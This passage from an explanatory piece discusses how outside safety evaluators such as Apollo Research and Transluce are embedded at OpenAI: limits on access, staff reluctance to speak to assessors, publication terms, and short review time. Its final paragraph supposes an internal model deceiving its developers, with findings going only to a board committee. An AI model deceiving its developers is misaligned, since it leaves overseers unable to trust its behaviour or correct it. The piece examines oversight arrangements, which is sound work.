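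That restriction matters because assessors can seldom find an unrecorded problem by reading documents. UCSF's biosafety committee first heard about the forbidden plasmid from a technician, and a technician at OpenAI might hesitate to approach an assessor who would then inform the company. In October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if the company was right, other employees may now be more careful about talking to evaluators.

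Apollo did win some protection against concealment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

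Access is also of limited use to evaluators who have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's.

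Transluce's agreement allows its staff to examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but not to publish any results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the committee would know, but people outside the company would learn of it only if OpenAI agreed to tell them or a law required it.
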